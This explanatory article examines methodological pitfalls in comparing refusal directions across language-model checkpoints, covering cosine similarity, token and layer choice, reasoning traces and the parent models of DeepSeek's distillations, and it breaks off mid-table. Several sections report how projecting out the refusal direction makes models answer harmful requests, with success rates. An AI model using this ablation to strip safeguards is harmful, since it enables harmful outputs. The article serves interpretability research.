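# Methodological pitfalls in comparing activation directions across model checkpoints

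## Directions, checkpoints and what a comparison claims

Researchers who study language model internals often represent a concept, such as refusal or harmfulness, as a direction, meaning a vector in the model's activation space along which prompts that involve the concept differ from prompts that don't. Developers keep training models after someone has extracted such a vector, so researchers often ask whether the direction survived the training. For example, a developer might take a chat model that refuses harmful requests and train it further on long worked solutions from a stronger model, a procedure known as reasoning distillation. Finding out whether the refusal direction survived takes at least three measurements. For most of the distilled models that DeepSeek released in 2025, the question also rests on the false premise that distillation started from a chat model.

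The activations in question belong to the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, and describe the layer in two steps:

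$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attention (Attn) brings in information from the current token and earlier ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Because every layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, all the layers write into one shared space, which usually has a few thousand coordinates.

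A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights at one stage of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but has had little or no training as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations makes it answer requests. Developers usually then apply preference training or reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some answers over others, and the result is called an "instruct" or "chat" model. Reasoning models also learn to write out a chain of thought before the answer. Some learn this through RL on problems whose answers a program can check, and others through distillation, where developers fine-tune a smaller model on text from a larger one. The order of the stages varies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a base model, without SFT first.

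### Extracting a direction and using it

Most of the vectors in this literature come from a subtraction. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, records the activation $h$ at one extraction site (a token position and a layer), averages within each set, and takes the difference:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(t)$$

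This is the difference-in-means vector. Its orientation is the line along which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them. To compare vectors $r_A$ and $r_B$ from two checkpoints, researchers mostly use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(r_A, r_B) = \frac{r_A \cdot r_B}{\|r_A\|\,\|r_B\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposites. It ignores length. It also takes for granted that both checkpoints use the same coordinates, which further training can upset, and it compares two estimates from finite samples of prompts, so sampling noise alone keeps it below 1.

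A vector can also serve as a tool. Adding it pushes an activation toward the average of the harmful prompts:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Projecting it out removes whatever part of the activation lies along it, with $\hat{r} = r/\|r\|$ for the vector rescaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

If $r = (2, 0)$ and an activation is $(3, 1)$, adding $r$ once gives $(5, 1)$ and projecting it out gives $(0, 1)$. The length of $r$ affects the result of addition but not of projection or the cosine, so two vectors with a cosine of exactly 1 can still have very different effects when added at full length.

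The refusal direction is the best-known product of this method. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from four existing collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, they computed the difference in means at every layer and every template token after the instruction. For each model, they kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts. Projecting this vector out at all layers and token positions sharply reduced refusals on a test set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added it at the layer it came from, the models refused harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

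Later work has narrowed that conclusion. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after projecting out a safety-derived direction, refusal rates stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on prompts that models decline for reasons other than safety. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found the same intervention less reliable in four reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30% (relative). So even a perfectly preserved refusal direction may not account for all of a model's refusals.

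The name also covers two different contrasts. Arditi and colleagues sort prompts by content, into harmful and harmless. Yamaguchi and colleagues sort them by outcome, into those consistently refused and those consistently answered, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) likewise subtracts non-refused prompts from refused ones. The formula is the same, but the choice matters when comparing checkpoints. Sorting by content gives every checkpoint the same two sets of prompts, while sorting by outcome can give each checkpoint different sets, because further training changes which prompts a model refuses. Part of any difference between the two vectors may then come from the prompts.

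### Three meanings of "the direction persists"

Even when the extraction is identical in both checkpoints, a claim that the old direction persists in the new checkpoint can mean that the two vectors point the same way (high cosine), that the old vector still separates harmful from harmless prompts in the new checkpoint's activations, or that adding or removing the old vector still changes what the new checkpoint does. These claims about orientation, reading and steering are often all true or all false together, as people tend to expect, but this is not mathematically required.

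An invented model with a two-coordinate residual stream is enough to distinguish them. In the old checkpoint, activations average $(2, 0)$ on harmful prompts and $(0, 0)$ on harmless ones, so the old vector is $(2, 0)$. The model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1. Below are three different ways further training could have gone.

The new vector can keep the old one's orientation even when the old vector no longer separates the prompts or steers the model. Suppose harmful prompts now average $(0.2, 0)$, harmless ones still average $(0, 0)$, and individual prompts in both groups scatter along the first coordinate with a standard deviation of 2. The new vector is $(0.2, 0)$, and its cosine with the old one is 1. But the gap between the groups is now tiny relative to the scatter. Assuming normal distributions, the best cut-off on the old vector sorts about 52% of prompts correctly,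 compared with 50% by chance. Suppose also that the output of the later layers no longer depends on the first coordinate and the model no longer refuses anything. Steering with the old vector then has no effect.

A direction can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after it has stopped affecting refusal. Suppose that in the new checkpoint harmful prompts average $(1, 10)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$, with a scatter of 0.2 on the first coordinate, and that refusal now depends on whether the second coordinate exceeds 5. The new vector is $(1, 10)$, and its cosine with the old one is about 0.10. A cut-off at 0.5 along the old vector still sorts over 99% of prompts correctly, so a researcher who looked only at the cosine would be wrong to report that the direction had gone. Adding the old vector has no effect on refusal, however, because it changes only the first coordinate.

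The old vector can pass a steering test while failing the other comparisons if the model has two routes to the same behaviour. In one such model, harmful prompts have a mean activation of $(0, 2)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$, the scatter on the first coordinate is the same in both groups, and the model refuses when the sum of the coordinates exceeds 1. If the old vector is $(2, 0)$, its cosine with the new vector is 0, and it classifies prompts no better than chance. But adding it to a typical harmless activation gives $(2, 0)$, which exceeds the threshold, so the model refuses. Projecting it out of a typical harmful activation leaves $(0, 2)$ unchanged, so the model still refuses. The two steering tests give different results, which is a reason to report both.

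Something close to this last pattern occurs in real models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted refusal vectors from the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from an SFT checkpoint built on it, and found a very low cosine between them. Yet adding the base model's vector to the SFT checkpoint raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 0.01 to 0.85. Projecting the same vector out left the refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 0.99. The direction largely persisted when tested by addition, even though the cosine indicated that it had not. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base vector has limited forward transferability, which is a fair summary across their models but obscures this case.

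Researchers still commonly compare directions by cosine similarity. For instance, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) plots pairwise cosines of refusal directions between base and post-trained versions of three models. Such a plot supports a claim about orientation, but a claim about reading or steering needs its own experiment.

### Which checkpoint is the parent

All three claims are about change, so each needs a starting point. For a distilled model, the starting point is its parent, the checkpoint whose weights the developers loaded before training on the teacher's text. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on text from DeepSeek-R1, a teacher with 671 billion parameters, but took none of their weights from it. R1's residual stream also has a different number of coordinates from those of the distilled models, so a direct cosine between an R1 vector and a distilled model's vector is undefined.

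DeepSeek made six distilled models by fine-tuning existing open models for two to three epochs on about 800,000 samples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek's model card and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* list the same six starting models.

| Distilled model | Parent | Kind of parent |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base, mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base, mathematics |
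| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct |

Only the 70B model fits the opening question as it stands, because distillation turned a chat model with its own post-training into a reasoning model. The other five started from base models, so the researcher has to ask a different question, such as whether distillation created a refusal direction or altered any weaker one the base model already had.

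The parent checkpoint is easy to get wrong because secondary descriptions disagree with DeepSeek's. Two NVIDIA pages, including the one for *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, give the base model as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, but DeepSeek's card gives "Llama3.1-8B-Base". *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written Chinese text, describes the 7B distillation as Qwen2.5-7B plus DeepSeek's reasoning data. This leaves out the mathematical training that produced the actual parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose card lists Qwen2.5-7B as its base model.

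Someone who trusts the NVIDIA pages will compare R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two are siblings: both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, and neither descends from the other. Write $r_B$, $r_I$ and $r_D$ for the refusal vectors of the base, instruct and distilled models. Then

$$r_D - r_I = (r_D - r_B) - (r_I - r_B)$$

The first bracket is the effect of distillation, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the effect of Meta's post-training on the instruct model, which the distilled model never went through. If distillation had left the vector unchanged, so that $r_D = r_B$, the researcher would find the same very low cosine between the siblings that Du and colleagues found between the base and instruct vectors of this family. The researcher might well then wrongly conclude, from a correct measurement, that reasoning distillation had destroyed the refusal direction.

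A high cosine between siblings would mislead in the other direction, because it would look like the direction had survived when the two models could have arrived at similar vectors separately. There is some evidence that distilled models pick up refusal habits from their teacher. The R1 pipeline included safety training on 106,000 annotated prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no safety-specific training is documented for the distilled models. They also found that the same opening sentences in the chain of thought led to broadly similar refusal outcomes in the Llama-8B and Qwen-7B distillations, whose parents come from different companies. They suggest a common inheritance from R1 as one possible explanation, though they tested only a small number of prompts. If they are right, some of the refusal in these models came from R1 and not from the parent models.

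Qwen describes Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a chat model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the better starting point for fine-tuning, and its model cards advise against using the series for anything but mathematics. A researcher who wants a more ordinary chat model as the "before" checkpoint may therefore choose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Comparing it with the distilled model mixes the effects of mathematical training, distillation, and the general instruction tuning that only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received. Using Qwen2.5-7B instead removes the effect of instruction tuning but still mixes the other two. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B isolates the effect of distillation, even though its answers to harmful prompts may look odd.

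Checkpoints whose labels suggest a sequence can also be siblings. The SFT model that Du and colleagues call an intermediate checkpoint is Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Another team made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on its own data, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does not descend from it. The base-to-SFT and base-to-instruct comparisons each follow a real line of descent. The SFT-to-instruct comparison shows how well a vector transfers between two separately post-trained models, but it cannot show what Meta's later stages did to a refusal direction that its own SFT stage had produced.

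## Which token the direction is read from

After identifying the right parent checkpoint, a researcher must choose which token to read the direction from. The same harmful and harmless prompts, run through the same checkpoint, can give very different vectors at the last word of the instruction and a few tokens later. Reading both checkpoints at the same token removes the most basic error, but a direction can still look intact at one token and badly altered at another.

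### What each token can carry

Attention in these models is causal, so the vector at a token never reflects later tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give the example of a user who asks how to kill the lights in a room. The vector at "kill" cannot reflect "the lights", and a vector can reflect the whole request only at the end of the instruction.

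The chat template then adds a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference between harmful and harmless prompts at these tokens must have come from the instruction through attention. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last template token, and in an ordinary chat model that word often determines whether it refuses. This suggests that the tokens inside the instruction carry its content, while the last template token carries a summary of it and a developing decision about whether to refuse. The architecture allows this division but doesn't guarantee it, so it needs checking.

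A token's own identity cancels in the subtraction at a template token, which is the same in both sets of prompts, but not at the last instruction token, which can differ. If the harmless prompts mostly end in a full stop and the harmful ones mostly don't, the difference-in-means vector at the last instruction token partly encodes punctuation. Fine-tuning is unlikely to change how a model represents full stops, so this component could make a direction look more stable than the concept is.

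### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at the next

Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the instruction with the last token of the template in three chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They first left out the template tokens after the instruction. On harmful instructions from the standard AdvBench collection, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The template tokens evidently contribute to refusal, although all three models still refused most requests without them.

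The main experiment tested prompts whose harmfulness did not match the model's response, namely harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each position and layer, the team averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre and those of accepted harmless prompts to get another, then measured which centre the mismatched prompts were closer to. At the last instruction token, both kinds of mismatched prompt were mostly closer to the centre for prompts of the same harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to the centre for prompts that got the same response, though in Llama-2 this appeared only in the later layers.

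The way Zhao and colleagues chose accepted harmful prompts weakens half of this result. According to their appendix, they looked for these prompts separately at each position, and at the instruction token they counted a prompt as accepted if the model accepted it without the template tokens. The model may refuse some of those prompts in normal use, which would help explain why they resemble the refused ones. The refused harmless prompts don't have this problem. They came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, and they show the same switch between the two positions.

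The team also extracted a difference-in-means vector at each position, in both cases mainly from refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts, so the position was the main thing that changed. In Llama-2 the average cosine between the two vectors was around 0.1. For comparison, the refusal vector had an average cosine of 0.57 with the activations of new prompts that the model refused and -0.14 with those of prompts it accepted. Even so, when added at the best layer, the vector from the instruction made Llama-3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and the one from the template made it refuse 100%. In the other two models the instruction vector had a much weaker effect.

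Zhao and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect refusal in different ways, using a task where harmfulness and refusal call for opposite answers. They asked the model whether a user's prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the instruction vector to harmless prompts moved the answer towards "Certainly", as if the prompts were harmful. Adding the template vector mostly left the answer at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. They conclude that the instruction vector represents harmfulness and the template vector mainly represents a surface signal to refuse.

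The test doesn't compare the two vectors under quite the same conditions. The team added the harmfulness vector only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal vector to every token because the refusal vector had almost no effect when added only to the instruction. Still, a vector that has almost no effect on the instruction tokens probably isn't what the model uses there to represent harm.

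The paper also compares the last instruction token with two tokens before it and every template token after it. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of awkward case were grouped by their content in all three models. The paper presents the work as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and allows that the two concepts may be interleaved in other ways elsewhere. That caution seems right, because the evidence supports a strong difference in emphasis between the positions but not a complete separation of harmfulness and refusal.

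### What a mismatch does to a comparison

Suppose a researcher reads a direction from the old checkpoint at the last instruction token and from the new one at the last template token. For Llama-2, the cosine between the two directions would be about 0.1 even if the checkpoints were identical. The direction would seem to have been almost entirely lost, when the researcher had only compared the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction.

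A comparison can accidentally use directions read from different tokens in the two checkpoints. An automatic search for the best position may choose a different token in each checkpoint, and "the last token" can be a different token under a different template. If a paper reports only "the refusal direction" for each checkpoint, readers can't tell whether both directions were read from the same token.

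Matching the positions removes that error, but researchers must still choose which concept to follow. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they began to accept harmful instructions. They measured how much closer those instructions lay to the harmful centre than to the harmless one at the last instruction token, and found that this score barely changed. Someone who read only that token would correctly report that the harmfulness direction had survived, but would miss the change in behaviour.

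The same experiment also shows that the split is incomplete. At the last template token, the team subtracted the average for accepted harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding the resulting vector to harmless prompts produced high refusal rates, though slightly lower ones after more fine-tuning. The model had accepted both groups, so they should hardly have differed along a refusal direction if the position encoded only the decision. The last token therefore also carried something tied to the prompts' content that could still trigger refusal.

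The token position also affects how closely the prompts must match across checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues extracted separate vectors for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The vector for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity with the other categories of 0.6 at the last instruction token and 0.89 at the last template token. Changing the mix of harmful topics between checkpoints would therefore distort a comparison of harmfulness directions, read from the instruction token, more than one of refusal directions, read from the template token.

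### The answer position changes more than the text

If post-training mostly changes how a model responds, activations should change more at tokens near the response than at tokens of the text it was given. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on a task unrelated to refusal, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a given German text. The study covered six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The prompt presented the text, then the question, then a cue for the answer.

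Laubrock trained linear probes, classifiers that score an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, on one checkpoint and applied them to the other. One set of probes read the average activation over the text, and another read the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. The measure was $d'$, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, computed as

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

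where AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random AI text above a random human one and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and 2 to about 0.92.

At the text positions, moving a probe to the other checkpoint lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged over models. At the last position, the average drop in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9, depending on the collection of texts. The moved probes usually kept some discriminative power there, but for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper texts they fell almost to chance.

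The contrast is large, but the result for whole texts is less certain than it looks. With a limited number of texts, $d'$ has a maximum, and two probes that both reach it will show no loss regardless of what changed in the model. This happened in 89% of the values for textbook summaries and 67% for newspaper segments. The short chat messages are the informative case because they were harder to classify, and the largest loss there for any model was still only 0.16. Averaging over a whole text may also hide changes that a single-token reading would detect, so part of the gap between the sites could come from averaging.

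A direction can transfer poorly between checkpoints even when the information is still there. Laubrock measured the loss in transfer against a probe trained and tested on the same checkpoint, and such probes could still separate the classes at the last position after post-training. But in four of the six families, they separated them less well than in the base model on at least one collection. Post-training had partly rearranged the representation at the answer position and, in some models, also degraded it.

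Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints (activation patching). For the textbook summaries, the base version of the model Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 when it answered the question itself, and the fine-tuned version had -0.04. Giving the fine-tuned version the base model's activations for the text, at layer 16 of 32, left its $d'$ at -0.11. Giving it the base model's activations for the positions after the text raised its $d'$ to 0.41, which restored nearly the whole difference. In earlier layers, up to layer 12, the text positions carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2, the other model that Laubrock traced this way.

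Whether refusal behaves like authorship would need to be tested. If it does, a refusal vector read from the last instruction token will tend to look better preserved than one read from the last template token. Two papers could then reach different conclusions about the same pair of checkpoints because they used different tokens, even if both measurements were correct.

### The end of the thinking block

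Reasoning models add another candidate, the last token of the thinking block. This block contains the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and sits between the template and the answer. Its last token serves the same function as the last template token in a chat model, since both come just before the answer, but it also follows a whole trace that the chat model doesn't have. At the end of the instruction, both kinds of model have processed the same prompt, but a reasoning model may not decide how to respond until much later.

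In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared the two positions in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful instructions that the model refused and 100 harmless ones to extract one difference-in-means vector at the end of the instruction and another at the end of the thinking block. They then subtracted each vector at all token positions while the model responded to 100 other harmful prompts that it normally refused. The percentages below are the best results across layers.

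| Vector subtracted | Reasoning trace | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| End of instruction | Original | 39% |
| End of thinking | Original | 43% |
| End of instruction | Removed | 70% |
| End of instruction | Rewritten during steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

With the trace held fixed, the two positions gave nearly the same result. The rates differed by 4 percentage points, but a rate of about 40% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap is no reason to prefer either position. The similar rates also don't show that the vectors point the same way, and the team didn't report the cosine between them. The team used only one model.

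The remaining rows are more informative about the trace than about the position. The same vector had a much larger effect when the original trace was absent, and a larger one still when the model could write a new trace. When the team removed the steering but kept a trace from the steered run, the model answered 48 of the 100 prompts and refused the other 52. The trace text alone therefore changed the outcome on about half the prompts. Yang and colleagues read this as evidence that the activations and the trace jointly maintain refusal, though they add that they haven't shown which steps in a trace matter.

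Yamaguchi and colleagues also extracted vectors before and during the reasoning in four models, averaging over the template tokens after the prompt for the first vector and over every token of the trace for the second. The cosines between the two were generally low. Position probably explains much of this, but the comparison can't show how much, because the vectors also came from different selections of examples. The team sorted whole prompts by outcome for the first vector and individual prompt-trace pairs for the second.

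Their steering results show that the choice of token can reverse a comparison between models. After they projected out the end-of-prompt vector, R1-Distill-Llama-8B still refused 10.1% of 487 test prompts and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 4.1%. When they projected out the trace vector instead, the rates were 0.4% and 3.9%. The Llama model's refusals therefore appear to depend less on a single direction than the Qwen model's when the vector comes from the end of the prompt, but more when it comes from the trace. The team chose a separate layer for each vector, and the models had different refusal rates to begin with, so these results are a reason for care in choosing where to read the direction, but they don't establish a ranking of the models.

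### When two checkpoints write different traces

An activation at the end of the thinking block depends on which trace the model wrote. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much the trace affects the model's compliance. For each of 2,446 prompts, they sampled five traces, and for each trace five answers. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. They then compared the spread of scores across all answers to a prompt with the spread among answers that shared a trace.

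When the trace was held fixed, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in the Llama distillation, from 0.230 to 0.118 in the Qwen distillation, from 0.105 to 0.065 in Qwen3-8B, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Part of each drop comes from computing the standard deviation within small groups. If only one of 25 answers complies, the standard deviation over all 25 is about 0.2, while the average within the five groups is below 0.1, even if the traces had no influence.

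Prompts where the outcome varied between traces give more direct evidence. For one request about identity theft, the Llama distillation wrote five traces. Three led to refusal in all ten answers sampled from each, and two led to full compliance in all ten. When the team supplied only an opening sentence and let the model write the rest, two sentences with almost the same meaning gave average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. On prompts like these, the outcome is settled after the end of the instruction and before the end of the thinking block.

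This creates a problem for comparing checkpoints. Even with identical prompts, two checkpoints that write different traces receive different inputs by the time they reach the end of the thinking block. Write $r_M[T]$ for the vector extracted from checkpoint $M$ while it reads traces written by checkpoint $T$. The difference that a researcher would normally measure splits into two parts:

$$r_B[B] - r_A[A] = \big(r_B[B] - r_A[B]\big) + \big(r_A[B] - r_A[A]\big)$$

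Only the first bracket measures a change in how the model represents its input, because it compares two networks on the same text. The second compares one network on two different texts.

The second part can be large on its own. For example, two checkpoints might process any given trace identically. At the end of the thinking block, the first coordinate of the activation is 4 if the trace ends in a decision to refuse and 0 otherwise, and the second is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Traces end in a decision to refuse for 90% of harmful prompts with checkpoint A, 10% with checkpoint B, and no harmless prompts with either. The vectors are $(3.6, 2)$ and $(0.4, 2)$, and their cosine is about 0.65. If we run both checkpoints on A's traces, the cosine is 1.

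Greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token, doesn't solve this. It removes the randomness, and Yang and colleagues used it so that others could reproduce their runs. But a slight change in the weights can still change an early token, and the rest of the trace may then differ too.

One remedy is to have both checkpoints read the same traces. This isolates the first bracket and takes little compute, because a model can process a finished trace in one pass instead of writing it token by token. However, at least one checkpoint then reads text that it might never have written, so its activations may not resemble those in normal use. The difference can also depend on which checkpoint wrote the traces. It is safer to have both checkpoints read both sets, which takes two rounds of writing and four of reading. If one checkpoint is a chat model that never learned to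 write a thinking block, even this version uses it in a quite unnatural way.

Two models may also make different decisions after the same text. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave both R1 distillations the same opening sentences, and one of these, about the identity-theft request, produced an average score of 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model, although the overall results were broadly similar. Checkpoint comparisons are meant to find differences that remain when the text is the same, but these two models also had different base models.

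The other remedy is to sample several traces per prompt from each checkpoint and average the activations. With $n$ prompts and $k$ traces per prompt, the variance of the average along any one coordinate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trace}}^2}{nk},$$

where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances between prompts and between traces of the same prompt. If they are equal, going from one trace to five cuts the variance by 40%. Spending the same effort on five times as many prompts, with one trace each, cuts it by 80%. Extra traces are therefore mainly worth having when suitable prompts are scarce, or when the researcher needs them to find out which prompts a model refuses consistently.

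Averaging also takes a lot of computing, because the model has to generate every trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts, or close to 10,000 per model, and used most of them to extract their directions. Their default pipeline took around 200 hours on an A100 GPU, including the steering experiments.

Above all, averaging can't remove a systematic difference between the traces. In the invented example, sampling a million traces from each checkpoint would give a very precise cosine of 0.65. That would be a fair measure of how the two checkpoints differ when each runs as usual, but not of whether they represent the same text differently. Neither Yamaguchi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested either remedy on vectors from two checkpoints, so the size of the trace effect in practice is still unknown. Reading at the end of the instruction avoids the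 effect entirely, but misses any decision reached during the reasoning.

### Padding and batching

The code that batches prompts is a smaller source of error. To run many prompts at once, researchers add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If the padding goes on the right and the code takes the last position, it reads a padding token for every prompt except the longest. Padding on the left keeps the real last token at the end. Even then, the activations may differ slightly from those of a prompt run alone, because of rounding or the way the code numbers positions and masks the padding.

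An informal replication of the refusal-direction work on Qwen-1.8B-Chat compared vectors from batched prompts with vectors from prompts run one at a time. Their cosine similarity was above 0.95 at almost every layer, with a slight dip around layers 7 to 10. The vectors from unbatched prompts were also slightly but consistently better for steering. The replication tested only one old, very small model and didn't isolate the cause of the difference, so 0.95 can't be used as a general tolerance for padding effects.

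An error of this size couldn't produce the cosine of 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal. But it could affect a claim that one training method preserves a direction at 0.98 and another at 0.95, especially if the two checkpoints ran with different batch sizes. Hardware can also add small differences. Laubrock found that answer scores from two types of graphics processor differed by up to 0.10 in log-odds in half precision, a number format that rounds heavily, and so compared each run only with a baseline from the same hardware. The equivalent check for directions is to extract the vector from one checkpoint twice, once batched and once unbatched, before comparing it with anything else.

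## Which layer the direction is read from

Fixing the token still leaves many directions to choose from, because each token has a separate activation at every layer. A 32-layer model yields 32 difference-in-means vectors at the last template token, and they can point in quite different directions. Researchers who compare checkpoints usually handle this in one of three ways.

The simplest method is to compare the same layer in both checkpoints, such as layer 14. This assumes that the layer has the same function before and after training, which is plausible when one checkpoint was fine-tuned from the other, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and often changes them only slightly. But longer training could move a step of the computation a few layers earlier or later. A concept that had only moved to a different layer would then look as if it had changed.

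Another policy is to choose the layer separately for each checkpoint, usually the one where the vector steers or classifies best. This allows for the direction moving to a different layer between checkpoints, but it assumes that a search can reliably find equivalent layers and that vectors from different layers are comparable.

Researchers can also compute the cosine at every layer and report the whole profile. This takes little extra compute, because a single pass through the model produces the activations for all layers. The profile still pairs layers by number, so a shift in depth can look like a change in the concept unless the researcher also compares every layer of one checkpoint with every layer of the other. The profile also doesn't show which layers matter for refusal, and two readers may draw different conclusions from the same curve.

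### Searching for the best site

The best-known search is the one Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal directions. Generating full answers for hundreds of candidate vectors would take too long, so they scored each candidate by its effect on the first token of the reply. For each model family they listed one or two tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I" (for "I cannot") in Llama-3. They added up the probabilities of these tokens to get $P_{\text{refusal}}$ and took the log-odds:

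$$m = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

This refusal metric is positive when the listed tokens have more than half of the probability. The search then has six steps:

1. Compute the difference in means at every layer and every template token after the instruction, using the training prompts.
2. Project each candidate out and average $m$ over a separate validation set of harmful prompts. A lower average means that the model has become less likely to refuse.
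3. Add each candidate and average $m$ over harmless validation prompts. Drop the candidate if the average isn't above 0.
4. Project each candidate out on the harmless prompts and measure how much the next-token probabilities change, using the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Drop the candidate if the result isn't below 0.1.
5. Drop candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector may simply encode an output token such as "I".
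6. Keep the remaining candidate with the lowest score from step 2.

The selected layer and token position varied a lot across the 13 models. The direction came from the last token in nine models, the fifth-last in three and the second-last in one. The selected layer was 44% of the way through the network in Llama-2 7B, 65% in Llama-2 13B and 26% in Llama-2 70B. In Qwen 72B, which has 80 layers like Llama-2 70B, it was 78% of the way through. These are different models, not checkpoints of one model, so some of the variation may reflect real differences between them. Still, these results give little reason to expect two searches to select the same depth.

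Some of the selected vectors also only just passed the cut-offs. Llama-3 70B's had a score of 0.126 in step 3, where the minimum is 0, and Llama-2 13B's had a KL divergence of 0.092. Light fine-tuning could make either vector fail a cut-off, and the search would then choose another site even if the direction at the original site hadn't changed. The validation prompts can also change. The team removed harmful prompts on which a model's refusal metric was negative, so fewer would remain for a checkpoint that refuses less.

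Scoring by the first token can fail because, as Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC*, "I" can also open a helpful answer, and a refusal can open with other words. In a reasoning model, the first token may only start the chain of thought. Their method scores candidate directions by activations instead of output. They add a candidate to the activations on harmless prompts and measure the cosine similarity to those on harmful prompts. They also project it out of the activations on harmful prompts and measure the similarity to those on harmless ones. They then choose the candidate with the highest sum of the two similarities, and report steering results comparable to those of earlier methods. This helps when two checkpoints phrase their refusals differently. However, the team measures similarity only in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations differ most,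 and those layers can change with training, which adds another possible difference between checkpoints.

### When two searches choose different sites

A hypothetical grid of two layers and two tokens shows how separate searches can create a difference. In this example, fine-tuning did not change the direction at any site and only slightly changed the scores from step 2.

| Site | Direction in both checkpoints | Score in A | Score in B |
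|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, fifth-last token | (1, 0) | **-5.2** | -5.0 |
| Layer 12, last token | (0.8, 0.6) | -4.1 | -4.0 |
| Layer 16, fifth-last token | (0.6, 0.8) | -4.6 | -4.7 |
| Layer 16, last token | (0.28, 0.96) | -5.1 | **-5.2** |

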